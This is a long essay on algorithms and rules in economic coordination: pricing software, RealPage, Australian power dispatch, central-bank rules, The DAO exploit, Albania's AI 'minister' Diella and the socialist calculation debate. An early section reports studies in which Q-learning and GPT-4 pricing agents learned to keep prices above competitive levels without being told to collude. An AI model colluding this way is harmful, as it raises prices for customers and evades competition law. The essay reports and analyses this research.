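Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road might each sell 1,000 litres a day at a profit of 20 cents a litre, or 200 dollars. If one cuts its price by 5 cents, it sells 1,800 litres at a profit of 15 cents, or 270 dollars. If the rival's owner checks prices once a week, the first station makes an extra 490 dollars before she responds. But if the rival has a program that matches any cut within minutes, the first station is soon selling 1,000 litres at 15 cents and making 150 dollars. If both owners foresee this, neither cuts the price, and drivers pay more than they would if the stations reacted slowly.

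In this example somebody instructed the program to match price cuts. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs could learn such behaviour by themselves. They simulated two firms that set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every available price, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random.

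With two firms, the programs' profits were on average 85% of the way from competitive to monopoly levels. If each firm would earn $100 a day under competition and $200 under a shared monopoly, each would have made $185. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices went back up. Economists regard this pattern as a sign of collusion, because the punishment makes undercutting unprofitable.

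These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on stable pricing strategies, and few real markets would give them that many. The result also depended on the programs' design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when programs also calculated what they would have earned at the prices they hadn't chosen.

With language models, slow learning is no longer an obstacle to algorithmic collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, though they were not instructed to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. A shop owner who writes instructions for such an agent may therefore unknowingly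 influence what her customers pay.

Prices may stay high even without a threat to punish firms that undercut their rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, proved that prices can end up near the monopoly level when one firm uses a standard learning algorithm and its rival chooses a profitable strategy against it. That strategy can be one that never reacts to the first firm's prices, which makes it hard for a regulator to detect the problem by looking for threats in the code.

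Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. No public record shows which stations use it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. This method could misclassify some stations, but it's hard to see why such errors alone would produce higher margins only where both stations appeared to have adopted.

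Each owner can still overrule her program, so it doesn't have the final say over her. Customers can't rely on that power, because no single owner decides the general level of prices. Competition law doesn't help them much either. American law forbids agreements to fix prices, but a firm may generally charge a high price if it sets that price independently.

### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords who used it supplied confidential data, such as the rents on signed leases, and the software used data from competing landlords to produce its recommendations. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, arguing that this was unlawful sharing of information among competitors. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

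Landlords' freedom to reject the software's recommendations may not have helped tenants much. The Justice Department alleged that the software made accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it, for instance through a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. The recommendations could also raise rents without being binding, as long as enough landlords followed them. Calder-Wang and Kim studied rents in buildings that used such software and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent.

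The Justice Department and RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. Under the terms, which needed a judge's approval, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and it may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate lawsuit by tenants, landlords agreed to pay more than $140 million.

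The settlement deals with competitors who were pooling secrets through one supplier. It wouldn't prevent what happened in Calvano's simulation, where the programs had access only to each other's public prices. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids anyone to coerce a business into adopting the price that a shared pricing algorithm recommends. The law is meant to keep a suggested price from becoming an order, the distinction drawn in the taxi example.

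### Electricity dispatch

In electricity markets, programs do issue orders. Supply must match demand at every moment, or the grid can fail, so power stations have no time to negotiate. In eastern Australia, a program run by the Australian Energy Market Operator sets how much each large power station must produce every five minutes. Many American grids work similarly.

Plant owners first submit offers that state how much power they can supply and at what price. Suppose demand is 150 megawatts (MW). Plant A offers 100 MW at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, and plant B offers 100 MW at 50 dollars. If *a* and *b* are the amounts the two plants produce, the program minimises 20*a* + 50*b*, subject to *a* + *b* = 150 and a maximum of 100 for each plant. A therefore supplies 100 MW and B supplies 50 MW. One more megawatt would have to come from B, so both plants receive B's price of 50 dollars. Over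 an hour, A earns 5,000 dollars and B earns 2,500.

Hayek might have approved of letting the plants' owners name their own prices, which Uber's drivers can't do, because the owners can then use what they know about their fuel and machinery. He might have disliked the requirement that they produce whatever amount the program sets once it has run. Australian rules allow a generator to disobey only if complying would endanger the public or risk damaging equipment. In 2015 a court ordered the power company Snowy Hydro to pay 400,000 Australian dollars for failing to follow dispatch instructions.

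An Uber driver can decline a trip, so in this respect the dispatch program has more authority over a power station than Uber's program has over a driver. But the dispatch program's authority is easier to check. The rules are public, anyone can propose changes to them, and the operator publishes the offers the next day. A generating company that suspects a mistake can compare its instructions with the offers, whereas a driver who suspects Uber of taking too much can't see the fare.

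Public rules don't guarantee fair prices. In the example, A can supply only 100 of the 150 MW, so the grid needs B whatever B charges. If B offers its power at 500 dollars, the program will still choose it, and the price for all 150 MW will rise to 500 dollars. B can raise the price this way even though the program follows its rule. Regulators limit this with price caps and by watching for generators that exploit their position.

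A price cap can also cause trouble. In June 2022, very high prices in eastern Australia triggered a temporary cap of 300 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, which was below some plants' fuel costs. Many generators withdrew their offers, leaving the program without enough power to choose from. The operator's staff ordered individual plants to run, and on 15 June they suspended the market. They restored normal trading on 24 June. The electricity supply continued throughout because the rules gave identifiable people the authority to take over from the program, and those people still knew how to run the grid.

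## What has happened when a rule or program was given the last word?

During the Australian electricity crisis of 2022, the market operator's staff could take over from the dispatch program. Some economists and programmers have argued that nobody should have this power in certain matters, because people who can step in at any time can't credibly promise not to.

### A promise the central bank wants to break

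Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the economists' version in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, so it announces that it will build no dams there. But people know the government will want to protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build there anyway, and the government then builds the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

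The same problem affects central banks. If prices rise faster than workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Inflation that everyone expected has no such effect, because wages already allow for it. Suppose unemployment is 6% when people predict inflation correctly, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. The bank measures harm as four times the unemployment rate plus the square of the inflation rate, with both rates in percent.

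| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank creates | Unemployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6% | 24 |
| 0% | 2% | 4% | 20 |
| 2% | 0% | 8% | 32 |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 28 |

The bank promises zero inflation. If people believe it, the bank does best by breaking its promise and creating 2%, which reduces the harm from 24 to 20. People who can work this out will expect 2% from the start. The bank then does best by creating the 2% they expect, since zero inflation would now push unemployment up to 8%. The resulting harm is 28, whereas it would have been 24 if the bank had been unable to break its promise.

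Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow simple rules, and that institutions should make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could legislate the rules, with each change taking effect only after two years. Congress could still change the rules, but no longer by surprise. Wiener had worried that people would correct a machine too late, but this proposal delays corrections on purpose.

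### Friedman's computer

Milton Friedman had already proposed a strict rule for other reasons. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), he wanted the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to increase the money supply by the same percentage every year, somewhere between 3% and 5%, whatever the state of the economy. He believed that changes in the money supply take effect after long and unpredictable delays, so officials who try to fight a recession may add to the next boom. He also disliked giving a few officials so much power. Later he suggested that a computer could replace the Federal Reserve. Its program would be simpler than the taxi company's fare formula, because it would only multiply last year's money supply by a fixed number such as 1.04.

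The rule works if people spend money at a steady rate. Total spending equals the quantity of money times its "velocity", the number of times a year the average dollar changes hands. Suppose the quantity of money grows by 4% in a year and the economy produces 3% more goods. If velocity stays the same, prices rise by about 1%. But if velocity falls by 6%, total spending falls by about 2%, and firms must cut prices or production. The computer would still add 4%, because the rule doesn't adjust to changes in the economy.

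American velocity had followed a fairly steady trend for decades, but it became erratic in the early 1980s, partly because banks had begun to pay interest on current accounts. The Federal Reserve had put targets for money growth at the centre of its policy in 1979 and stopped doing so in 1982. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The interest-paying accounts also made it less clear what counted as money. A computer can't follow a rule about money until somebody decides what counts, and whoever decides has some of the discretion that the rule was meant to remove. In 2003 Friedman told the *Financial Times* that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success, and that he was no longer sure he would push it as hard as he once had.

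Central banks found a less drastic way to deal with the temptation shown in the table. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker who counts only two units of harm for each point of unemployment would create 1% inflation instead of 2%. Measured on the original scale, the harm is then 25, nearly as low as under a promise nobody could break. New Zealand's 1989 law combined central bank independence with a public inflation target, and the governor could lose the job for missing it. Many countries have since adopted inflation targets, which fix the goal but let people decide how to reach it.

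Argentina adopted a stricter rule in 1991, when a law fixed the peso at one US dollar and required the central bank to hold reserves to match the pesos it issued. Inflation had exceeded 2,000% in 1990, and by 1994 it was below 5%. Because people trusted the rule, many borrowed in dollars. When a long slump began in 1998, Congress could have repealed the law at any time, but the dollar debts made that difficult. If the peso fell to a third of its value, a shopkeeper who earned pesos and owed 10,000 dollars would owe 30,000 pesos instead of 10,000. Congress gave up the fixed rate only in January 2002, after riots, a run on the banks and the president's resignation.

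### The DAO

In 2016 a group of programmers went further and tried to write a contract that nobody could change. They used Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers that keep identical copies of a ledger and run the same programs. Its currency is ether. Once a program is on the ledger, no single owner can alter or stop it unless the program itself allows this.

Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the program for The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund without managers. Investors would vote on which projects to finance, and the program would pay out the money. By the end of May they had put in about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million and about a seventh of all the ether in existence. Under the terms on the fund's website, any description in ordinary language was only educational, and if it conflicted with the code, the code "controls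 and sets forth all terms".

The code contained a mistake. When an investor left by moving her share into a new fund, the program paid out the share before reducing her recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this with another program, which responded to each payment by requesting the next before The DAO's program reduced the balance. With a share of 100 ether, 30 such requests would yield 3,000. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. An anonymous open letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that The DAO's terms made the ether a legitimate reward, since the code had allowed every step.

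The code also stopped the new fund from paying anything out for about four weeks, which gave the others time to react. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Ethereum's developers proposed an update that would block transactions involving the attacker's fund, but dropped it when researchers found that anyone could cheaply exploit the update to clog the network. The remaining option was a "hard fork", in which the computers on the network would adopt a changed ledger that returned the investors' ether.

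In mid-July, holders of ether could vote on the fork, with one vote per unit. About 87% of the votes were in favour, but the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether, and the vote was not binding. The developers still made the fork the default in Ethereum's most widely used software, so anyone who installed the update without changing the settings accepted it. The fork took effect on 20 July. Most miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger, adopted the changed version, and investors could withdraw their money.

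A minority refused and kept the original ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. Anyone who owned ten ether before the split now owned ten on each ledger. The investors had recovered their money on the new ledger, but the attacker still held it on Ethereum Classic.

### Who had the final say?

The terms gave the last word to the code, and the code had it as long as everyone ran the same ledger. No investor or programmer could cancel a withdrawal, and a court order would have had no effect on the program. But the code ran only because people kept their computers running it, and enough of them acting together could replace the ledger. The developers could write the fork but couldn't force anyone to install it. Miners who switched alone would have earned a currency that nobody accepted. The final say therefore belonged to a loose group with no membership list or agreed voting procedure.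 The developers had unusual influence in that group because they chose the software's default. Even on Ethereum Classic, the code prevailed because the users had decided that it should.

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, so American securities law had applied to their sale regardless of The DAO's own terms.

Supporters of the old ledger liked the slogan "code is law". The phrase comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates what people do, alongside law, social norms and markets. He argued that the public should ask whose values software serves, since people write it and could write it differently. His argument does not imply that a court or a community should accept whatever a program does.

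David Post, another legal scholar, criticized even Lessig's version. He doubted that politics should settle which values software contains, and preferred to let people choose among competing systems. The split of Ethereum fits Post's view fairly well, because both sides got the ledger they wanted. But a ledger is easy to copy, while two groups that disagree about how to run a power grid can't each have a complete grid.

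Tim Wu argued in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003) that people also write code to escape the law, much as companies hire accountants to avoid tax. File-sharing programs were Wu's main example, and The DAO's terms look like another attempt. James Grimmelmann raised a more fundamental objection in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019). What a program on a ledger does depends on how the network runs it, which depends on a continuing agreement among people. On 20 July 2016, a change in that agreement changed the outcome even though The DAO's code stayed the same. Grimmelmann is right that the code's effect depends on people, but an investor who loses money in ordinary circumstances can't reopen the agreement by herself.

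### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his new government, responsible for public procurement. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. "Bids have been definitively removed from the hands of ministers," Rama said (MercoPress, 2025), and he promised that they would be completely incorruptible. His reasoning resembled Friedman's, since both wanted to transfer discretion from officials who might misuse it to a machine.

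Diella's role was much smaller in the legal documents than in the speeches. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the president's decree didn't list Diella among the members of the cabinet. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul these provisions, and the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026.

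The court published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform that serves as an instrument for processing procurement data and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. The court held that a technological system can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility stays with the body or official to whom the law gives that power. It also required human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone might have manipulated its data.

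The court rejected the case because of limits on its own jurisdiction, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports. It did not rule that the appointment is constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

Diella therefore has no legal power to make decisions. The official authorized to award a contract must still make the decision and answer for the result. Albania's procurement law, as amended in 2024, allows AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions, monitor contracts, and automate the freezing and unfreezing of a tender after a complaint (Brojka, 2026, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*). The last use comes closest to a decision, because a wrongly lifted freeze could let a contract go ahead before anyone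 has dealt with a valid complaint. The amendments don't say which institution is liable when a system malfunctions.

Officials have also been slow to build the promised system. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reported that the head of the procurement agency said in September 2026 that the project was still in development and the technical specifications were barely finished. Rama has said that the specifications run to 450 pages, that the World Bank has approved them and that construction can begin, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. In the same remarks, he said that ministries no longer run tenders because a central purchasing body had taken them over, a reform that needed no AI.

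By November 2026 Rama had also softened the original promise. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes and said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. He had earlier set 2027 as the date for completing the reform, according to NOA's *Rama* (2026).

Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that developed and runs Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. None of the accused had been indicted when IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported the accusations in August. The suspect tenders don't include Diella's own development, and El País found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. Still, the case shows what is wrong with calling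 a program incorruptible, because the people who write its specifications or choose its data can take bribes. Brojka adds that a model trained on past tenders could learn to favour the companies that won them corruptly, and make their success look legitimate.

### Rules that people can't agree to undo

Rama could drop Diella tomorrow without asking anyone else to act. Ethereum's users had to move together, and that need can keep a rule in force even when everybody wants it gone. Suppose 100 shops use a payment system with a bad rule. Each shop earns a dollar a day for every other shop on the same system. A new system with a better rule would earn each shop that uses it an extra 20 dollars a day. A shop that moves alone earns 20 dollars instead of 99. If all of them moved, each would earn 119. Moving pays only if a shop expects at least 40 others to move as well, so if each expects the rest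 to stay, all 100 stay, even though nobody enforces the old rule or would punish a shop for leaving.

The DAO's investors had several advantages in overcoming this problem. They had a deadline of about four weeks, an obvious wrongdoer, a small community that knew its leading developers, and a large share of the currency. The victims of a later accident had fewer of these advantages. In November 2017 a user of Parity, a program for storing ether, accidentally disabled a piece of code that hundreds of accounts relied on, which froze about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million. In April 2018 developers proposed a change that would have released the money without taking any from anyone else. About 55% opposed it in a vote weighted by ether holdings, and the network never adopted it, although Ethereum's users had the same power to change the ledger as in 2016.

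Many of the opponents in 2018, however, wanted to keep the rule because they thought a second rescue would make every later transaction uncertain. Kydland and Prescott gave much the same reason for making rules slow to change. A rule that is hard to undo protects people who have relied on it, and a saver with money in an Argentine bank had good reason to want the fixed exchange rate to be hard to abandon. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a rule survives because people can't organise against it or because enough of them want to keep it. If it falls quickly once somebody offers a date and a default, as the developers did in 2016, that suggests people had been unable to organise.

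A program can also become harder to undo after people adopt it. Under the Albanian plan, businesses would stop gathering documents for each bid because Diella would manage a virtual file on every company, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. If agencies then gave up their own procedures, a future prime minister could still switch the system off with a signature, but tenders would stop until thousands of companies and dozens of offices agreed on another way to handle the paperwork. The suspension that the Constitutional Court requires will be practical only if officials still know how to run a tender without the program.

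## Could a computer plan a whole economy?

Under the Albanian plan, software would help compare bids, but the bidders would still name their own prices. A program that planned a whole economy would have no bids to compare and would have to work out what every farm, mine and factory should make and which materials each should get. Economists argued about whether anyone could do this long before computers existed.

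### Mises and the missing prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate during the Russian civil war. Many Marxists expected socialism to abolish money as well as private ownership of land, factories and machines. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises argued that planners would then be unable to tell an economical method of production from a wasteful one. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) points out that Mises assumed the planners meant well and already knew which goods people should have, so they only had to find the best way to make them.

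One of Mises's examples was a railway. Suppose the line can go through a mountain or around it. The tunnel takes 3 million hours of work and 2,000 tonnes of steel, while the detour takes 2 million hours and 6,000 tonnes. The tunnel saves 4,000 tonnes of steel but takes a million more hours. If steel costs 1,000 dollars a tonne and labour 5 dollars an hour, the detour is cheaper by a million dollars. If steel costs 1,500 dollars, the tunnel is cheaper by a million. Without prices, the planners have no way to weigh the steel saved against the extra labour.

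Mises considered two substitutes for prices. The first was to compare things directly, as a lone farmer does when he decides between more pasture and more hunting, but Mises thought no single mind could follow all the connections in a modern economy. The second was to count everything in hours of labour. He objected that this ignores the scarcity of natural resources, so a table made from rare timber would be valued the same as one made from common pine if both took ten hours. Counting in labour hours also requires some way to compare an hour of a surgeon's work with an hour of a porter's.

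Mises accepted that a socialist country might keep markets for consumer goods. But if the state owns every steel mill and railway, nobody buys or sells steel, so it has no price. A new socialist government could use the old economy's prices for a while. In a later passage on Econlib, Mises asked what use the prices of 1900 would be to a planner in 1949.

### Lange's trial and error

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that planners could in principle find an efficient plan by solving a large set of equations. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve so many in practice. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to reach the solution without solving the equations.

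In Lange's scheme, people choose their jobs and buy consumer goods freely, but a planning board sets the prices of machines and materials. Factory managers must treat these prices as fixed. They choose the cheapest combination of inputs and expand production until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board watches for shortages and surpluses and adjusts prices in response. Suppose it prices steel at 100 a tonne, and factories request 1,200 tonnes while the mills offer 900. It raises the price to 120, and factories want only 1,000 tonnes while the mills offer 1,100. When it lowers the price to 115, both figures are 1,050 tonnes, and the board can stop adjusting.

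The rules of the job require managers to use these prices, which is not true of the prices Hayek described. The board also decides how much the country invests, which in a market economy results from many separate decisions.

In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) defend socialist planning but see a problem in Lange's method. While the board is still looking for the right price, factories have requested 300 tonnes more steel than exists. In a market, the steel goes to whoever pays most, but in Lange's scheme somebody has to decide which factories go without, and those factories may then fail to supply others. Hayek objected that conditions would change faster than the board could adjust its prices. Mises doubted that salaried managers could replace investors who stand to lose their own money.

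In his 1967 essay "The Computer and the Market", Lange wrote that if he were rewriting his earlier article, he would answer Hayek and Robbins with "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device that can overshoot or fail to settle. He also argued that the market's adjustments make some people richer and others poorer, while a computer can test many prices without these effects.

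He still did not want to abolish markets. He thought some problems might be too big for any computer, and shops selling consumer goods already worked well enough, so planners would have to check their forecasts against what people bought. He expected computers to be most useful for long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to an economy that the investment itself will change.

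Cottrell and Cockshott think Mises had a good answer to the one-second solution. Mises's answer was that the equations include what consumers would buy at prices they have never seen, which planners don't know.

### Adding up a plan in 17 minutes

Cottrell, an economist, and Cockshott, a computer scientist, wanted planners to solve an easier problem. The planners would start with a list of final goods and work out how much of everything the economy must produce to supply those goods.

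Suppose an economy makes only steel and coal. Each tonne of steel uses half a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal uses a tenth of a tonne of steel. Households want 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. Making just those amounts would use up 5 tonnes of steel and 45 of coal, so the planner raises both targets to 95. The larger targets need more inputs, so the planner raises them again to 99.5 tonnes of steel and 97.5 of coal, and then to 99.75 of each. After a few more rounds, both targets are very close to the exact answer, 100 tonnes.

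The same recipes can be used to calculate how much labour each product contains. If a tonne of steel takes 15 hours of direct work and a tonne of coal takes 8, they contain 20 and 10 hours in total once the work that went into their inputs is included. Cottrell and Cockshott would use these figures in place of Mises's missing prices. Workers would receive certificates for their hours and spend them in shops. If a coat that contains 10 hours of labour sells out at a price of 12 hours, the next plan would include more coats. If it sells only at 8, the next plan would include fewer.

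A real plan would have to cover about 10 million products, according to an estimate for the Soviet economy. Cottrell and Cockshott calculated how long the sums would take on a mid-1980s supercomputer that carried out 200 million instructions a second.

| Method | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 10²¹ | 1.5 million years |
| 20 rounds of approximation | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 years |
| 20 rounds, skipping inputs that a product doesn't use | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes |

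The last line assumes that the average product needs only about 100 direct inputs, which is reasonable because a bakery, for example, uses flour and ovens but not aircraft parts. The calculation leaves out the work of collecting the data, which Cottrell and Cockshott thought a national network of cheap computers could handle. Soviet planners never came near this level of detail; their first model of this kind, from 1960, covered 157 products.

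### Choosing the best plan in a thousand years

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), reaches a far more pessimistic result with a similar number of products. It starts from an estimate of 12 million products in the Soviet Union in 1983. A coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so planners need a separate figure for each product in each place. With a thousand places, a low guess for such a large country, the plan has 12 billion variables.

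Shalizi's planners also have more to do than add up inputs. They use linear programming, a technique that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent, to find the most valuable plan that the available resources allow. With *n* variables, *m* constraints and a permitted error of *ε*, the best guarantee Shalizi could cite was a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*).

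If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, *n*, the computing time grows roughly as *n*^3.5. A problem with a thousand times as many variables then takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012, good software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes. Shalizi generously assumed it took one second, but even then a problem with 12 billion variables would take about a thousand years.

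Accepting a rougher plan saves little computation, because the permitted error affects the computing time only through a logarithm. Calculating prices and letting factories do the rest, as Lange's board would, doesn't help either, since finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan. Planners could split the economy into parts and solve each separately, but the parts compete for the same workers and materials. Shalizi remarks that a computer that plans its own part and ignores the rest is very much like a firm.

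Shalizi explains the gap between 17 minutes and a thousand years in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), which answers an earlier paper of Cockshott's. Cockshott's method assumes that somebody has already decided how much of every good to make and that each good has one fixed recipe. Suppose instead that bakeries can use gas or electric ovens. The better choice depends on how badly others need the gas and the electricity, which depends on the methods they choose. Similarly, in Mises's railway example, planners can add up what the tunnel and the detour each require, but they can't tell from those totals which to build.

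Cottrell and Cockshott would compare the two routes by labour content. This gives an answer quickly, but its accuracy depends on how well labour time measures cost, and Mises's point about scarce timber is still an objection to that measure. Shalizi is right that the 17 minutes cover only one step of planning, though Soviet planners badly needed that step because their targets were often inconsistent with one another.

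Neither the thousand-year figure nor the 17-minute one is permanent. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that a different method can solve such problems in a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*^2.4. With that exponent, Shalizi's calculation gives about six months. The method is a theoretical result that nobody could simply run on 12 billion variables, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the algorithm. Shalizi also accepted that the limits of planning would recede as computers improved.

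Fixed costs may be a more lasting obstacle. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel even if it carries one passenger, so a plan can't include a tenth of a flight. All-or-nothing choices like this take the problem outside linear programming, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. But markets don't find the ideal plan in these cases either, and often produce monopolies. To match a market, a planner would only need to do as well as firms, which are also guessing.

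### Recipes that don't exist yet

Both calculations begin with a table of recipes, and Mises's followers in the Austrian school of economics deny that planners could fill it in. As Dapprich and Greenwood describe their position, people discover good methods of production by competing. When the shop across the road cuts its prices, for example, a baker looks for savings and finds that an overnight dough saves an hour's work. A faster computer wouldn't help planners fill in the table, because it can only process methods that someone has already discovered.

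The planners would also depend on what factory managers told them. A manager whose factory can make 100 tonnes has a reason to report 80 and get an easy target, and Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for such lying.

Cottrell and Cockshott accept that an economy needs experiments but deny that only capitalists can run them. They propose an "innovation budget", a share of the country's labour set aside for people with new ideas. Two or more separate agencies would award it, so an inventor rejected by one could try another. This might work well for inventions that somebody can describe in an application, and Shalizi notes that governments helped develop satellite navigation and microelectronics. It would probably work less well for the overnight dough, because the baker might never have thought the idea worth applying for.

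The Austrians therefore have a strong argument that planners couldn't just take over a market economy's recipes, but would also have to keep finding new ones. The Austrians haven't shown that only competition between privately owned firms can produce them. Dapprich and Greenwood consider the question open, and think the answer depends partly on what computers turn out to be able to do.

### When should headquarters own the café?

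Brynjolfsson and Hitzig study a smaller version of the question by asking who should own the parts of a firm. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. No contract can specify everything a manager ought to do, such as learning what the neighbours like to eat. Whether she does these things depends on what she expects to gain, which depends on who owns the café.

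Two numbers describe the business. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor, at least 1, by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs her café together with others. Local autonomy, α, is the value she could get from her effort without headquarters, as a fraction (between 0 and 1) of what the two could get together from her café.

Suppose there are two cafés, and a manager runs one of them together with headquarters. A week spent learning local tastes then adds 100 dollars to profit. The same week would add 30 dollars if she ran the café alone, so α is 0.3, and 200 dollars if headquarters controlled both cafés, so λ is 2.

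The parties share the profit by a rule called the Shapley value. They imagine every order in which the three of them could have joined the business, and each gets the average of what it adds on arrival. There are six orders:

- In three, the manager arrives before headquarters. Her week adds 30 dollars if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't.
- In one, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. Her week adds 100 dollars if the managers own their cafés, and 200 if headquarters owns both.
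- In two, she arrives last. Everything is already in the business, so ownership makes no difference.

If we leave out the last two, she gets 3 × 30 + 100, or 190 dollars, over the six orders if she owns her café, and 200 dollars if headquarters owns the cafés. She therefore has slightly more reason to make the effort when headquarters owns them. In general, this is true when λ is greater than 1 + 3α.

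The result changes if only the managers know their customers and they can't pass this knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café while its manager is absent, so the 200 falls back to 100. The managers should therefore own their cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion on a small scale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this conclusion by turning what managers know into data that headquarters can use.

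Headquarters must also be able to take in that data. The full model therefore has *N* local units, of which headquarters can process only *K*. With similar managers, central ownership is more efficient if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

The fraction *N*/*K* appears because every manager gives up her independence, while only the *K* units that headquarters can process benefit from coordination. In a chain of ten cafés with an α of 0.3, λ must exceed about 2.73 if headquarters can process five of them. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.37. A chain with a λ of 2 would meet the condition only after the improvement.

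The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A chain with λ below the threshold might still do better under central ownership, because the formula leaves out the extra effort that headquarters makes when it owns more. Nobody has measured λ for a typical firm, so the formula shows which way AI pushes ownership but not where firms will end up.

Some evidence for centralisation is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. These changes fit the model, but many other things also helped large chains grow.

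A national economy differs from a café chain in at least two ways. The model assumes that managers can do business with one another only through headquarters. That may be realistic for a franchise, but in an economy bakers and millers trade directly all the time, and this trade is the main alternative to a planner. A chain that plans badly can also lose customers to another chain, whereas a national planner's customers have no other supplier.

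### Knowledge can travel outward too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters has plenty of its own knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains, while much of the local work already follows a manual. If AI can copy a manager's knowledge for headquarters, it can also copy headquarters' knowledge for the manager. The owner of a single restaurant could then forecast demand as well as a chain does, and might not need the chain.

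In the model, this would raise α. If headquarters can already process all ten cafés and α rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the threshold rises from 1.37 to 1.98. *K* and α could easily rise together. If *K* doubles from five to ten while α rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the threshold falls from 2.73 to 1.98, so AI still shifts the balance toward headquarters, but by much less than if α had stayed at 0.3.

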